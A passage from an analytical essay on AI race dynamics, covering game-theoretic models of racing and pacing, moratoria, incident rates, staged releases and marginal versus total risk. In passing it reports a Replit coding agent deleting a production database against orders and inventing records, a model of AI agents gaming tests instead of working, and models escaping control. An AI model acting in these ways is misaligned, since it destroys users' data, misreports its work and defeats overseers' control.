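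Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh largely about facts, such as whether any developer has a clear lead and whether its rivals would slow down if it did.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion without a formal model. They argue that a race to AGI is in no major power's interest, because racing increases several risks, including war and loss of control, and because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a country's behaviour affects what its opponent does.

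### Could countries choose to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad the states think a loss of control would be.

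A simplified calculation shows why the cost of catastrophe matters. A safe victory counts as 1 and defeat as 0. Two equal states have even chances if they do the same thing, but a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses expects 0.85 minus 15 percent of the cost of catastrophe, so it prefers to pause once that cost exceeds about 2.3 times the value of winning safely. If its rival races, it still prefers to race, because in this simplified version pausing does not make the rival's AI any safer.

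Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" because both states want a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop. In their full model, both states pause if the harm from a catastrophe is high enough, even without trusting each other. If the harm is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In an uneven case, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

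A smaller advantage for the winner and moderate uncertainty about the technology both make a moratorium easier to sustain. Under such uncertainty, neither state can be confident that it would win by racing. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, because people increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

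This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because a poll can show that voters want caution but not that a government fears catastrophe more than defeat by a rival. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. Their affiliation does not affect the calculation, but the calculation assumes that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is high, and these polls and letters are the main support for that assumption.

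### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, and a third would weaken one of the firms' reasons for restraint. If one of three level firms pauses, the other two are still level. Neither can keep the danger low alone, so the firm that paused cannot count on a single leader's fear to protect it. A joint threat to race could still work, but each firm would have to watch more rivals.

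Gan's model suggests that racing gets worse with more labs. Under his assumptions, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Each lab in his model commits to a fixed share of compute for research, so labs cannot reward or punish one another over time as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. His figures are therefore a poor test of whether firms could maintain a pace by watching each other.

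Gan also derives how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly from an equal position. They slow down too if the commercial prize, divided by the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. The threshold is zero with two labs, so if one slows down, the other always does too. It is 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five. Gan's main scenario has a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one of three labs doesn't change the speed of the other two. With four labs and the same ratio, the other three would speed up. A lab that slows down improves its rivals' chances of winning, and if it has several rivals, they compete with each other for those better chances.

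*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) offers a more distant comparison. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owner does not want, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits the whole economy becomes. In one extension, N controllers each direct the agents of an equal share of the firms.

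A large controller has two reasons to behave differently from a small one. Diversion reduces the demand for labour, which lowers wages across the controller's firms and makes diversion less costly. But diversion also endangers the income of all those firms, which gives the controller a reason to prevent it. Both effects are proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of controllers. Because they work in opposite directions, Pinter finds that concentrating control can increase or reduce diversion.

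Which effect is larger depends on the danger. In Pinter's example of multiple equilibria, diverting a tenth of capacity creates a 39 percent chance of losing 99 percent of output. Under his formula, the concern about danger is then more than thirty times as strong as the gain from lower wages when little capacity is diverted. If the same diversion created a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of output, the gain from lower wages would be more than ten times as strong as the concern about danger.

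Pinter's controllers allocate existing AI capacity and do not choose how fast to build new models, so his result is little evidence about whether developers race. It does illustrate why a party that controls a small part of the total is less influenced by fear of a common loss. His main model also works against restraint in one way. A common loss would destroy the firms' income but not the agents' reward for apparent success, so the more likely the loss becomes, the less reason an agent has to do useful work. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave somewhat similarly when safety is so far behind that they stop waiting for it.

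### Firms that disagree about the danger

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard. If, in the invented example, one firm instead believes the hazard is 10 percent a year and the other believes it is 2 percent, the second firm values racing together at 14.3 times its current profit and pacing at 10 times, so it races.

The worried firm cannot change this by setting an example. If the two firms are level, it expects to be worth 6.7 times its current profit if it races too, but only 3.3 times if it keeps to half speed, because it would face the same danger while its rival took its customers. It therefore races, even though it believes both firms will probably be ruined. A worried firm with a lead could limit the danger, but only until the confident firm overtook it.

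So the least worried developer can determine how fast all the others move. Polborn reached a similar result by assuming that the most reckless player determines how great the danger is, whereas here it follows from disagreement about the hazard. Convincing the doubters with evidence would encourage more restraint than further alarming people who already believe in the danger.

### When most of the losses fall on others

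Even when this mechanism works perfectly, firms hold back only to protect their own profits. In the invented example, they race at any hazard below 5 percent a year. A hazard just under that level gives a 39 percent probability of disaster over ten years. The firms would accept that risk to their profits in exchange for faster growth, but the model includes no compensation for the public, whose lives are at risk.

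Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they counted any of society's losses. Their cutoffs are therefore the levels of danger at which restraint becomes profitable, and society could want restraint at a much lower level. In their model, the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left the AI industry in business would give firms no reason to slow down.

Voluntary restraint also may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

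### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

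We can't tell from such statements which view is right, because developers could sincerely want a common rule under either. If racing and pacing are both stable, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the others to do. A public statement could then help, although a firm can sign one without giving anything up.

Most of the promises that followed were about supervision. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei had proposed evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators would make pacing easier to sustain, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points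 out that it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

The pauses are better evidence, because they delayed the developers' own work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and had delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI, covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

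These pauses may reflect real restraint. The companies gave up working time while their rivals could continue, and a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also pause if it found itself above the safety threshold. If fear of commercial loss always kept companies from acting alone, these companies would not have paused.

But the pauses came after failures in which the companies' own models had got out of control. Such a company has good reasons to stop even if no catastrophe is possible, because it has to find the fault and may face lawsuits, investigations and customers who no longer trust it. A pause of a few weeks also sets a company back far less than years of slower development. If a developer slowed down because of an incident at a rival, with no incident of its own, that would be much stronger evidence that it feared a shared danger.

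Critics of pacing suggest that developers may support it out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The model leaves out one reason to take this warning seriously, because development costs nothing in it. Real developers spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, so an agreement to slow down could save them money even if there were no danger.

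The details of a pacing rule would help show whether it was meant to protect these companies. In the pacing profile, the leader waits for the firm behind to catch up, because a weaker firm adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. In this model, a rule that held newcomers back and preserved the leaders' advantage would not improve safety. It could improve safety if the newcomers were less careful, or if every additional developer increased the danger.

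## The view that releases add little shared danger, or reduce it

The models of racing and pacing assume that more capable AI can bring a catastrophe closer for everyone. People who doubt this point out that most of the harm AI has done so far has fallen on particular people for reasons that courts and companies can trace, and that AI use has grown much faster than the number of incidents. Some go further and argue that releases make everyone safer by revealing dangers and helping defenders.

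### Harms with a known victim

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal later made the airline honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to change nothing, then filled the gap with about 4,000 fake records. In both cases, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists, it was clear who had lost what and whose AI had failed, so the company responsible had a reason to prevent a repeat. If most AI harms are like this, contracts and courts can deal with them.

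The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument along these lines in the Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they argue that a company profits from being safe when people can trace a harm to it and make it pay, as in aviation and self-driving cars but not in social media.

The comparison also suggests that the argument fails for the worst losses. An AI catastrophe might cost far more than any company could pay, so fear of lawsuits would give the company little reason to prevent those losses, even if they were easy to trace.

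Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They do not claim that every AI harm is local, and in a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say resilience also matters for harms spread thinly over many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought that its dangers in hacking and biology could justify restrictions on what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such restrictions buy very little time, because rivals can match the best models within months and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are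 only months behind. On this reasoning, a single release adds little risk, because attackers would soon have something similar without it.

They also argue that society has coped with comparable tools before. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to the software they were testing, and fuzzers became a standard part of their work. In biology, a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill after getting advice from a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen their orders, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

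Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. They also accept that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

This leaves the public-good problem unsolved, because resilience is largely a public good too. A hospital that secures its network also protects others from attacks that could spread through it, but the hospital pays the whole cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together. If they are right, there is still too little protection against catastrophe, but the shortfall may be due more to governments and hospitals than to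 AI developers.

The risk of accidents, as opposed to misuse, depends largely on how quickly people hand dangerous work to AI. In the normal-technology view, as the AI Futures Project describes it in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, safety worries could keep people from relying on advanced AI for decades. The group disagrees, and also objects to calling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the AI controls anything dangerous.

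### Incidents per use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025, roughly as road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven.

The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the report's corresponding author and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Several other authors work for insurers or insurance brokers, and some for universities or AI developers. The report's outlook is optimistic for everyday failures but worrying for very large losses. Both conclusions help the case for insurance, since the first makes AI look insurable and the second gives companies a reason to buy cover.

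The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in a public database that relies on news reports and volunteers
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, content moderation and reports of child-abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child-abuse material
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, of which the analysts counted 173 over the three years

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures. The analysts divide each series by its value in the starting year, normally 2023, before averaging. They also recalculate the results leaving out each series in turn.

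| | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Use | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents per use | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

By this measure, the incident rate fell by about 80 percent in two years. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two series. It rose sharply in the version that leaves out the public database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures. The analysts attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

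A comparison within one company gives a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12 percent. The true improvement could be larger, because OpenAI may have searched harder for violations in 2025 and so found more of them.

The analysts warn against drawing strong conclusions from three annual figures. Their incident index combines actual harm, harm that a company prevented and harm alleged in court. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses. The analysts also suspect that incidents are increasingly going unreported, which would make the rate seem to fall faster than it does. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI describes two later incidents, in May and June 2026,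 that illustrate the risk of underreporting. They involved the software service RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, and became public only after a delay.

Even if the figures are right, the number of incidents can grow while the rate per use falls. In the report's data, use grew about 19-fold and the rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, so the number of incidents almost quadrupled. The rate would have had to fall by about 95 percent to keep the number level.

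The claim about shared danger mainly concerns the largest losses, which may be growing. The report compares Air Canada's refund with a later lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that Google's AI search feature made up claims that cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and according to the report, some could settle for millions of dollars each.

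A few court cases are weak evidence of a trend. With almost four times as many incidents, the worst one would probably be larger even if AI had not become any more dangerous. The falling rate also gives little reassurance about catastrophes. If a disaster costing $100 billion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, but three years of data would almost certainly not include one.

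### Learning from a limited release

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn." In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote him and work out when a profit-seeking developer would begin with a limited release, which they call beta testing.

Their model has one developer and two periods. Nobody knows at first how much harm the AI will do to people who don't use it. The developer can release it to everyone at once or to a limited number of users. The chance of learning how harmful it is rises with the number of people who use it in the first period, until learning is certain. In the second period, the developer either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. Harm to the public is proportional to the number of users, unlike in the models of racing.

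Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would each pay 10 per period for an AI product that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each user causes losses of 1,000 to the public and 150 to the developer. The developer's expected loss is 15 per user, which is more than the price, so releasing the product to everyone would lose money. But if the developer knew the product was safe, it could later earn 10 from each of a million people, so it is willing to lose some money to find out.

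Suppose a test on 100,000 people would certainly reveal the answer, a test on 25,000 would have a 50 percent chance, and both periods count equally. By the model's formula, the developer tests on all 100,000. A planner who also counted the public's losses would test on only about 18,000, even though that gives only a 43 percent chance of revealing the answer. If the test reveals nothing, neither releases the product. Both want to learn from a limited release, but the developer exposes more than five times as many people.

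The developer in the example would itself suffer a large loss. Guerreiro and colleagues consider two less favourable cases, in which the developer suffers either none of the harm to the public or only as much as a single household. A developer that suffers none of it releases to everyone at once, unless customers fear harm to themselves. Optimism has a similar effect. In the example, a developer that put the chance of danger at 5 percent would expect to lose only 7.5 per user, so it would skip the test.

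In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict its own product to learn about the risks to society. They consider Glasswing exactly the kind of limited release that the model in their paper predicts.

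Glasswing is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation, because Anthropic may have had other reasons. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic restricted access to prevent large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to give defenders time to patch their software. In the model, a limited release only reveals how much harm a wider release would do. But if defenders use the time to fix flaws, the limited release also reduces that harm.

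Developers also learn little about very rare dangers from limited releases. If one user in ten million would try to start a pandemic with a model's help, a test on 100,000 people would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. If it did include one, the test itself could cause the catastrophe. Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their main model that a developer can withdraw the AI after the first period and prevent further harm. They treat irreversible releases as a special case in which only the first period counts, so anything the developer learns comes too late to use. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

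Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator first decide whether to require a limited release, and then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider one. In the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they instead favoured compulsory testing together with liability for harm, and saw it as an advantage that developers would not need approval.

### Waiting for a rival to find out

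A developer can also learn from its rivals' releases. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each deploy a possibly unsafe AI technology now or test it privately and decide later. If one deploys now, everyone learns whether its technology is safe, while private tests may be less reliable. The firms use similar methods, so if one technology is unsafe, the other probably is too. A firm that deploys first also wins a larger market share.

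A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how competition can lead to early deployment. Two firms share a technology that has a 70 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, each firm earns 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, any firm that deploys it loses 30. A firm that deploys immediately therefore expects to lose 2 in the first period. If both firms wait, private tests reveal whether the technology is safe, and each expects to earn 7 in the second period.

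But a firm that deploys first while its rival waits takes 3 of the rival's later earnings. It then expects 7.1 over both periods, and its rival expects 4.9. If both deploy early, each expects 5. So each firm does better by deploying early whatever its rival does, and each then expects 5 instead of the 7 it would expect if both waited.

Now suppose that private tests reveal nothing and an unsafe product costs the firm 60. A firm that deploys alone in the first period expects to lose 1.9 overall, while its rival learns from the outcome and expects to gain 4.9. Together the firms would gain 3 if one went first, but neither is willing to, so the product never reaches the market.

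In the full model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little, and finally nobody would deploy early even if the firms made the decision together. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which a firm deploys early only because it expects its rival to. They call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

"Too little" here means less than would maximise the firms' joint profit, and the public may well prefer that. If an unsafe product in the second example also caused the public a loss of 1,000, the public's expected loss from the first deployment would be 300, a hundred times the firms' combined gain. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is best for no firm to deploy in the first period, unless the later period matters sufficiently more than the first. Their result therefore gives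 little support to the idea that early releases make the public safer.

### A head start for defenders

Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to fix those flaws before attackers discover them, so Project Glasswing could have reduced the danger even if Anthropic had learned nothing new about Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient. They want schools, hospitals and power companies to get help finding flaws too, because many lack the staff to do it themselves.

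The success of the head start would depend on how many of the flaws Mythos found were fixed in time, not just on how many it found. Someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and the people who run the software have to install it before attackers can find the flaw too. Suppose that 1,000 exploitable flaws exist, defenders find 600 of them, and users install fixes for 300 before attackers get a similar model. Attackers then have 700 flaws to look for instead of 1,000, which is a real improvement but only half as large as the 600 discoveries suggest. If news of the unfixed flaws leaked, attackers might find those sooner than they otherwise would.

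The benefit also depends on what would have happened without Mythos. If attackers were going to get a similar model within a few months anyway, every flaw defenders fixed before then was a gain. If Anthropic's work helped rivals reach that capability sooner, part of the head start only offset a danger the company had helped create.

The benefit came from restricting the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on the first day, attackers and defenders would have started using it at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short restriction can help defenders, but they don't think it can replace resilience. Glasswing is therefore a better argument for releasing powerful models in stages than for releasing them freely.

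### When a release would lower the danger

For a release to lower the danger of catastrophe, defenders have to make better use of the model than attackers do, and quickly enough to matter. Developers or governments have to act on what they learn from the release while a catastrophe is still avoidable, and they must have been unable to learn it about as quickly from safer tests. The release also must not speed up rivals so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.

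These conditions are easiest to meet for cyberattacks, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer, and a model that helps a terrorist design one may not help doctors as much. A release can therefore lower one danger while raising another. Suppose cyberattacks and engineered viruses each contribute 0.010 to the accumulated hazard, H. If a release cuts the contribution from cyberattacks to 0.006 but raises the contribution from viruses to 0.015, the total rises from 0.020 to 0.021, even though defenders against cyberattacks have benefited.

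If a release lowered the total risk of catastrophe, other people would benefit from it. The developer might then release too little or too late, because it wouldn't receive all of that benefit. A rule that slowed all developers' releases could also make a catastrophe more likely.

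## Whether the danger adds up from one developer to the next

Suppose three developers each release a model, and each release alone would carry a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of a catastrophe could be almost 3 percent or only 1 percent, depending on how the three risks combine.

If each of the three models has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that all three are safe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03 percent, which leaves a 2.97 percent chance of catastrophe. With two developers the chance would be 1.99 percent, so the third adds 0.98 percentage points. It adds slightly less than a full point because one of the others might have caused a catastrophe anyway.

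Now suppose all three developers use the same training method, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Either all the models have the flaw or none does, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent no matter how many developers use the method.

For some kinds of misuse, the total risk depends only on the least careful developer. A terrorist who can choose between three models will use the one with the weakest safeguards. If two developers each carry a risk of 1 percent and the third carries 4 percent, the total is 4 percent, and it would be 1 percent if the third were as careful as the others.

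Alternatively, the danger might come only from the developer that wins a race, because its AI is powerful enough to stop anyone else from building another. The total risk is then the average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning.

| What determines the danger | Total with three developers at 1 percent | What the third adds | Total if one developer removes its own risk |
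|---|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 1.99% |
| One flaw common to all | 1% | Nothing | 1% |
| The least careful developer | 1% | Nothing | 1% |
| The winner of an even race | 1% | Nothing | 0.67% |

When another release adds little danger, one developer's caution usually achieves little. If three developers' models share a flaw, the world is no safer until all three fix it.

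Real dangers probably come from a mixture of shared and separate flaws. If half of each developer's 1 percent risk came from a flaw common to all three and half from faults of its own, the total risk would be about 2 percent, and the third developer would add about half a percentage point.

Correlated failures also make it harder to reduce the danger by using several models. In the examples so far, one failure was enough for a catastrophe. But some catastrophes would happen only if every model failed at once, because hospitals and banks could otherwise switch to one that still worked. The chance that all three models fail is one in a million if their faults are independent, but a common flaw makes it one in a hundred, or ten thousand times as high. Buying from several companies may give little protection if their products all use the same open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026)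 point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a flaw in such a model can cause failures in many places at once.

So evidence that models share flaws would weaken the claim that each new release adds danger but strengthen the claim that nobody can escape it.

### Everyone's risk or only the winner's

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for independent risks and for a race in which only the winner is dangerous. In its model, a disaster harms all developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, and better performance improves its chance of winning.

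Each developer's safety level, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. Odds of 99 to 1 mean a 99 percent chance of safety, which is s / (1 + s). If the risks are independent, the probability σ that no disaster happens is the product of the developers' separate chances:

σ = [s₁ / (1 + s₁)] × [s₂ / (1 + s₂)] × … × [sₙ / (1 + sₙ)]

If only the winner can cause a disaster, σ is a weighted sum, where q is each developer's chance of winning:

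σ = q₁ × [s₁ / (1 + s₁)] + q₂ × [s₂ / (1 + s₂)] + … + qₙ × [sₙ / (1 + sₙ)]

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the performance of all the developers added together.

The choice of formula matters most for a weak and careless newcomer. Suppose two established developers each carry a risk of 1 percent, and a newcomer carries 20 percent but has only a 2 percent chance of winning. If the risks are independent, the total is 21.6 percent, and almost all of it comes from the newcomer. If only the winner matters, the total is about 1.4 percent, and most of it comes from the two leaders. A regulator would want to focus on the newcomer in the first case and on the leaders in the second.

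The right formula depends on the catastrophe. The weighted sum fits a future in which the first superintelligence takes control and nobody can build a second. The product is a better fit for the danger that a model helps someone make a virus, because that can happen even if the model's developer doesn't reach superintelligence first. But this assumes, at least, that the developers' models fail for separate reasons.

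Some of Jensen and colleagues' results hold under both formulas, including one about the price of computing power. In their model, higher performance can make safety harder to achieve, and θ measures how much harder. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If θ is 0.5, doubling both budgets multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.19. If θ is 1.5, it multiplies them by about 0.84, because the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety spending raises it. If the developers are identical, raising the price of computing power therefore lowers the danger only when θ is above 1.

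A large enough subsidy to one developer also makes a disaster very unlikely under both formulas. The developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can then spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it pays for more performance before the developer has a secure lead.

When two developers are unequal, the way their dangers combine determines which one a government should subsidise. A government that didn't know how they combine could make a disaster more likely by spending money on safety. Jensen and colleagues get these results by solving a model numerically, mainly with two developers, so the results show what could go wrong but don't measure how likely it is.

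### What a new lab does to the others

A new developer can also raise the danger by making its rivals hurry. One version of Gan's race model isolates this effect by dividing the industry's hazard by the number of labs, so that two labs and five labs are equally dangerous if they develop at the same speed.

Adding labs makes a catastrophe more likely because every lab speeds up. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, and that share falls from a half with two labs to a quarter with four. Each lab also has more rivals whose chance of winning the prize it can take by arriving early. Both effects raise a lab's hurdle for accepting a month of delay. Going from two labs to four raises that hurdle from 5 to 10.6 percent a month, and the share of computing power each lab puts into capability research rises from 11 percent to 95 percent, the maximum.

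The result depends on dividing the hazard by the number of labs. Gan does this to study the labs' incentives and does not claim that a real new lab would add no danger. He also considers a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total for three labs. In that version, a fourth lab at full speed raises the industry's accumulated hazard by a third, which increases a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to 84 percent.

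In this version the labs have less reason to hurry as their number grows. Each always counts the same fraction of its own hazard. And with many rivals, a lab's chance of winning is so low that a small head start adds little to it. Gan's formulas give these hurdles:

| Number of labs | Hurdle if the industry's hazard is fixed | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
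| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

So when each lab brings its own hazard, the finding that more labs make each lab race harder holds only up to three labs, and then it reverses. The total danger still rises with every lab from one to five, because the number of dangerous projects grows even though each may be slower. Gan calculated this with numbers he assumed and did not prove that it always happens.

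Neither version describes a flaw common to all labs. Dividing by N, the number of labs, gives the same total hazard as a common flaw would, because the total at a given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are. But a lab that slows down in Gan's model removes its own share of the hazard, whereas with a common flaw it would remove none and so have even less reason to slow down.

### The case for counting only what a release adds

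A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot undo its rivals' releases, so it should base the decision on the difference its own model would make. If criminals can already use three equally capable models, a fourth gives them no new abilities. Holding it back would deprive honest customers of a useful product without reducing the danger. A release might even reduce the danger if a safer model drew users away from a riskier one.

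This is a strong argument for judging releases by marginal risk. European transport has a similar rule, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the best existing ones, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing when a model exceeds the best closed models, and much lighter checks when it is well below them. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models and would benefit from lighter checks.

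However, the argument takes the other developers' decisions as given. An example from an online forum shows how much depends on this assumption. In it, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence. The first to succeed determines what happens to everyone, and its AI has a 90 percent chance of destroying humanity.

With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent, so the probability of doom is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 percent. With three, these figures rise to 99.2 percent and 89.28 percent. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the probability of doom, so it might conclude that it hardly matters whether it goes ahead.

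| Developers already going ahead | Probability of doom without one more | Probability of doom with one more | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 72 points |
| One | 72% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Two | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The increase is small only because the first two developers have already made doom likely. But each of the three can regard itself as the last to decide. If each reports that it adds 2.88 points, the reports sum to 8.64 points and leave out more than 80 points of the danger.

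Suppose each developer would accept raising the probability of doom by up to 10 percentage points for a chance at the prize. If both of its rivals go ahead, its own project adds only 2.88 points, so it goes ahead too. If only one rival goes ahead, its project would add 14.4 points, so it stops. The others reason the same way, so the only stable outcomes are that all three go ahead or that none does. If they could trust each other to stop, the probability of doom would fall from 89 percent to zero, and none of them would want to break the agreement. The 2.88-point figure is correct for a developer that cannot influence its rivals, but the three should not rely on it when deciding what to agree on.

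Small independent risks overlap much less. If each developer alone creates a 1 percent risk, the third still adds 0.98 percentage points to the total. A developer that calls its contribution negligible because others are already dangerous therefore needs to show either that the total risk is already very high, which would hardly be reassuring, or that its model poses the same dangers as theirs.

### Many small steps

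Marginal risk is also hard to determine because it depends on the baseline a developer compares its model with. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each new release, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing, a pattern they call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

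A rule might let a developer release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, compared with the models already available. If three developers each release two models a year, and each model adds exactly 0.1 points, then after five years they will have released 30 models and raised the yearly risk by 3 points without breaking the rule. A rule that capped the yearly risk at 0.5 points above its first-year level would have stopped the sixth release.

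Tse and colleagues accept this reply even though they favour judging single releases by their marginal risk. They say small increases can compound over successive releases, and advise developers to check from time to time whether the growth in capability calls for a stricter threshold.

Increases do not have to accumulate, though. If better defences lower the risk by 0.1 points between one release and the next, the total stays the same. Nobody has measured the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to tell whether the increases are accumulating, so the reply is a reason to track the total rather than evidence that it has risen.

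The comparison can also be misleading when an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one. The developer can't recall the open-weight model, and skilled users can remove its safeguards and share the result. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous abilities that a well-resourced group could get out of it. They also describe releasing such a model in stages. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider access through an online service came next, and the developer published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

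Aviation and nuclear power use fixed risk limits instead of comparing risk with a moving baseline. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American standard that an aircraft failure preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year at a nuclear plant as unacceptable.

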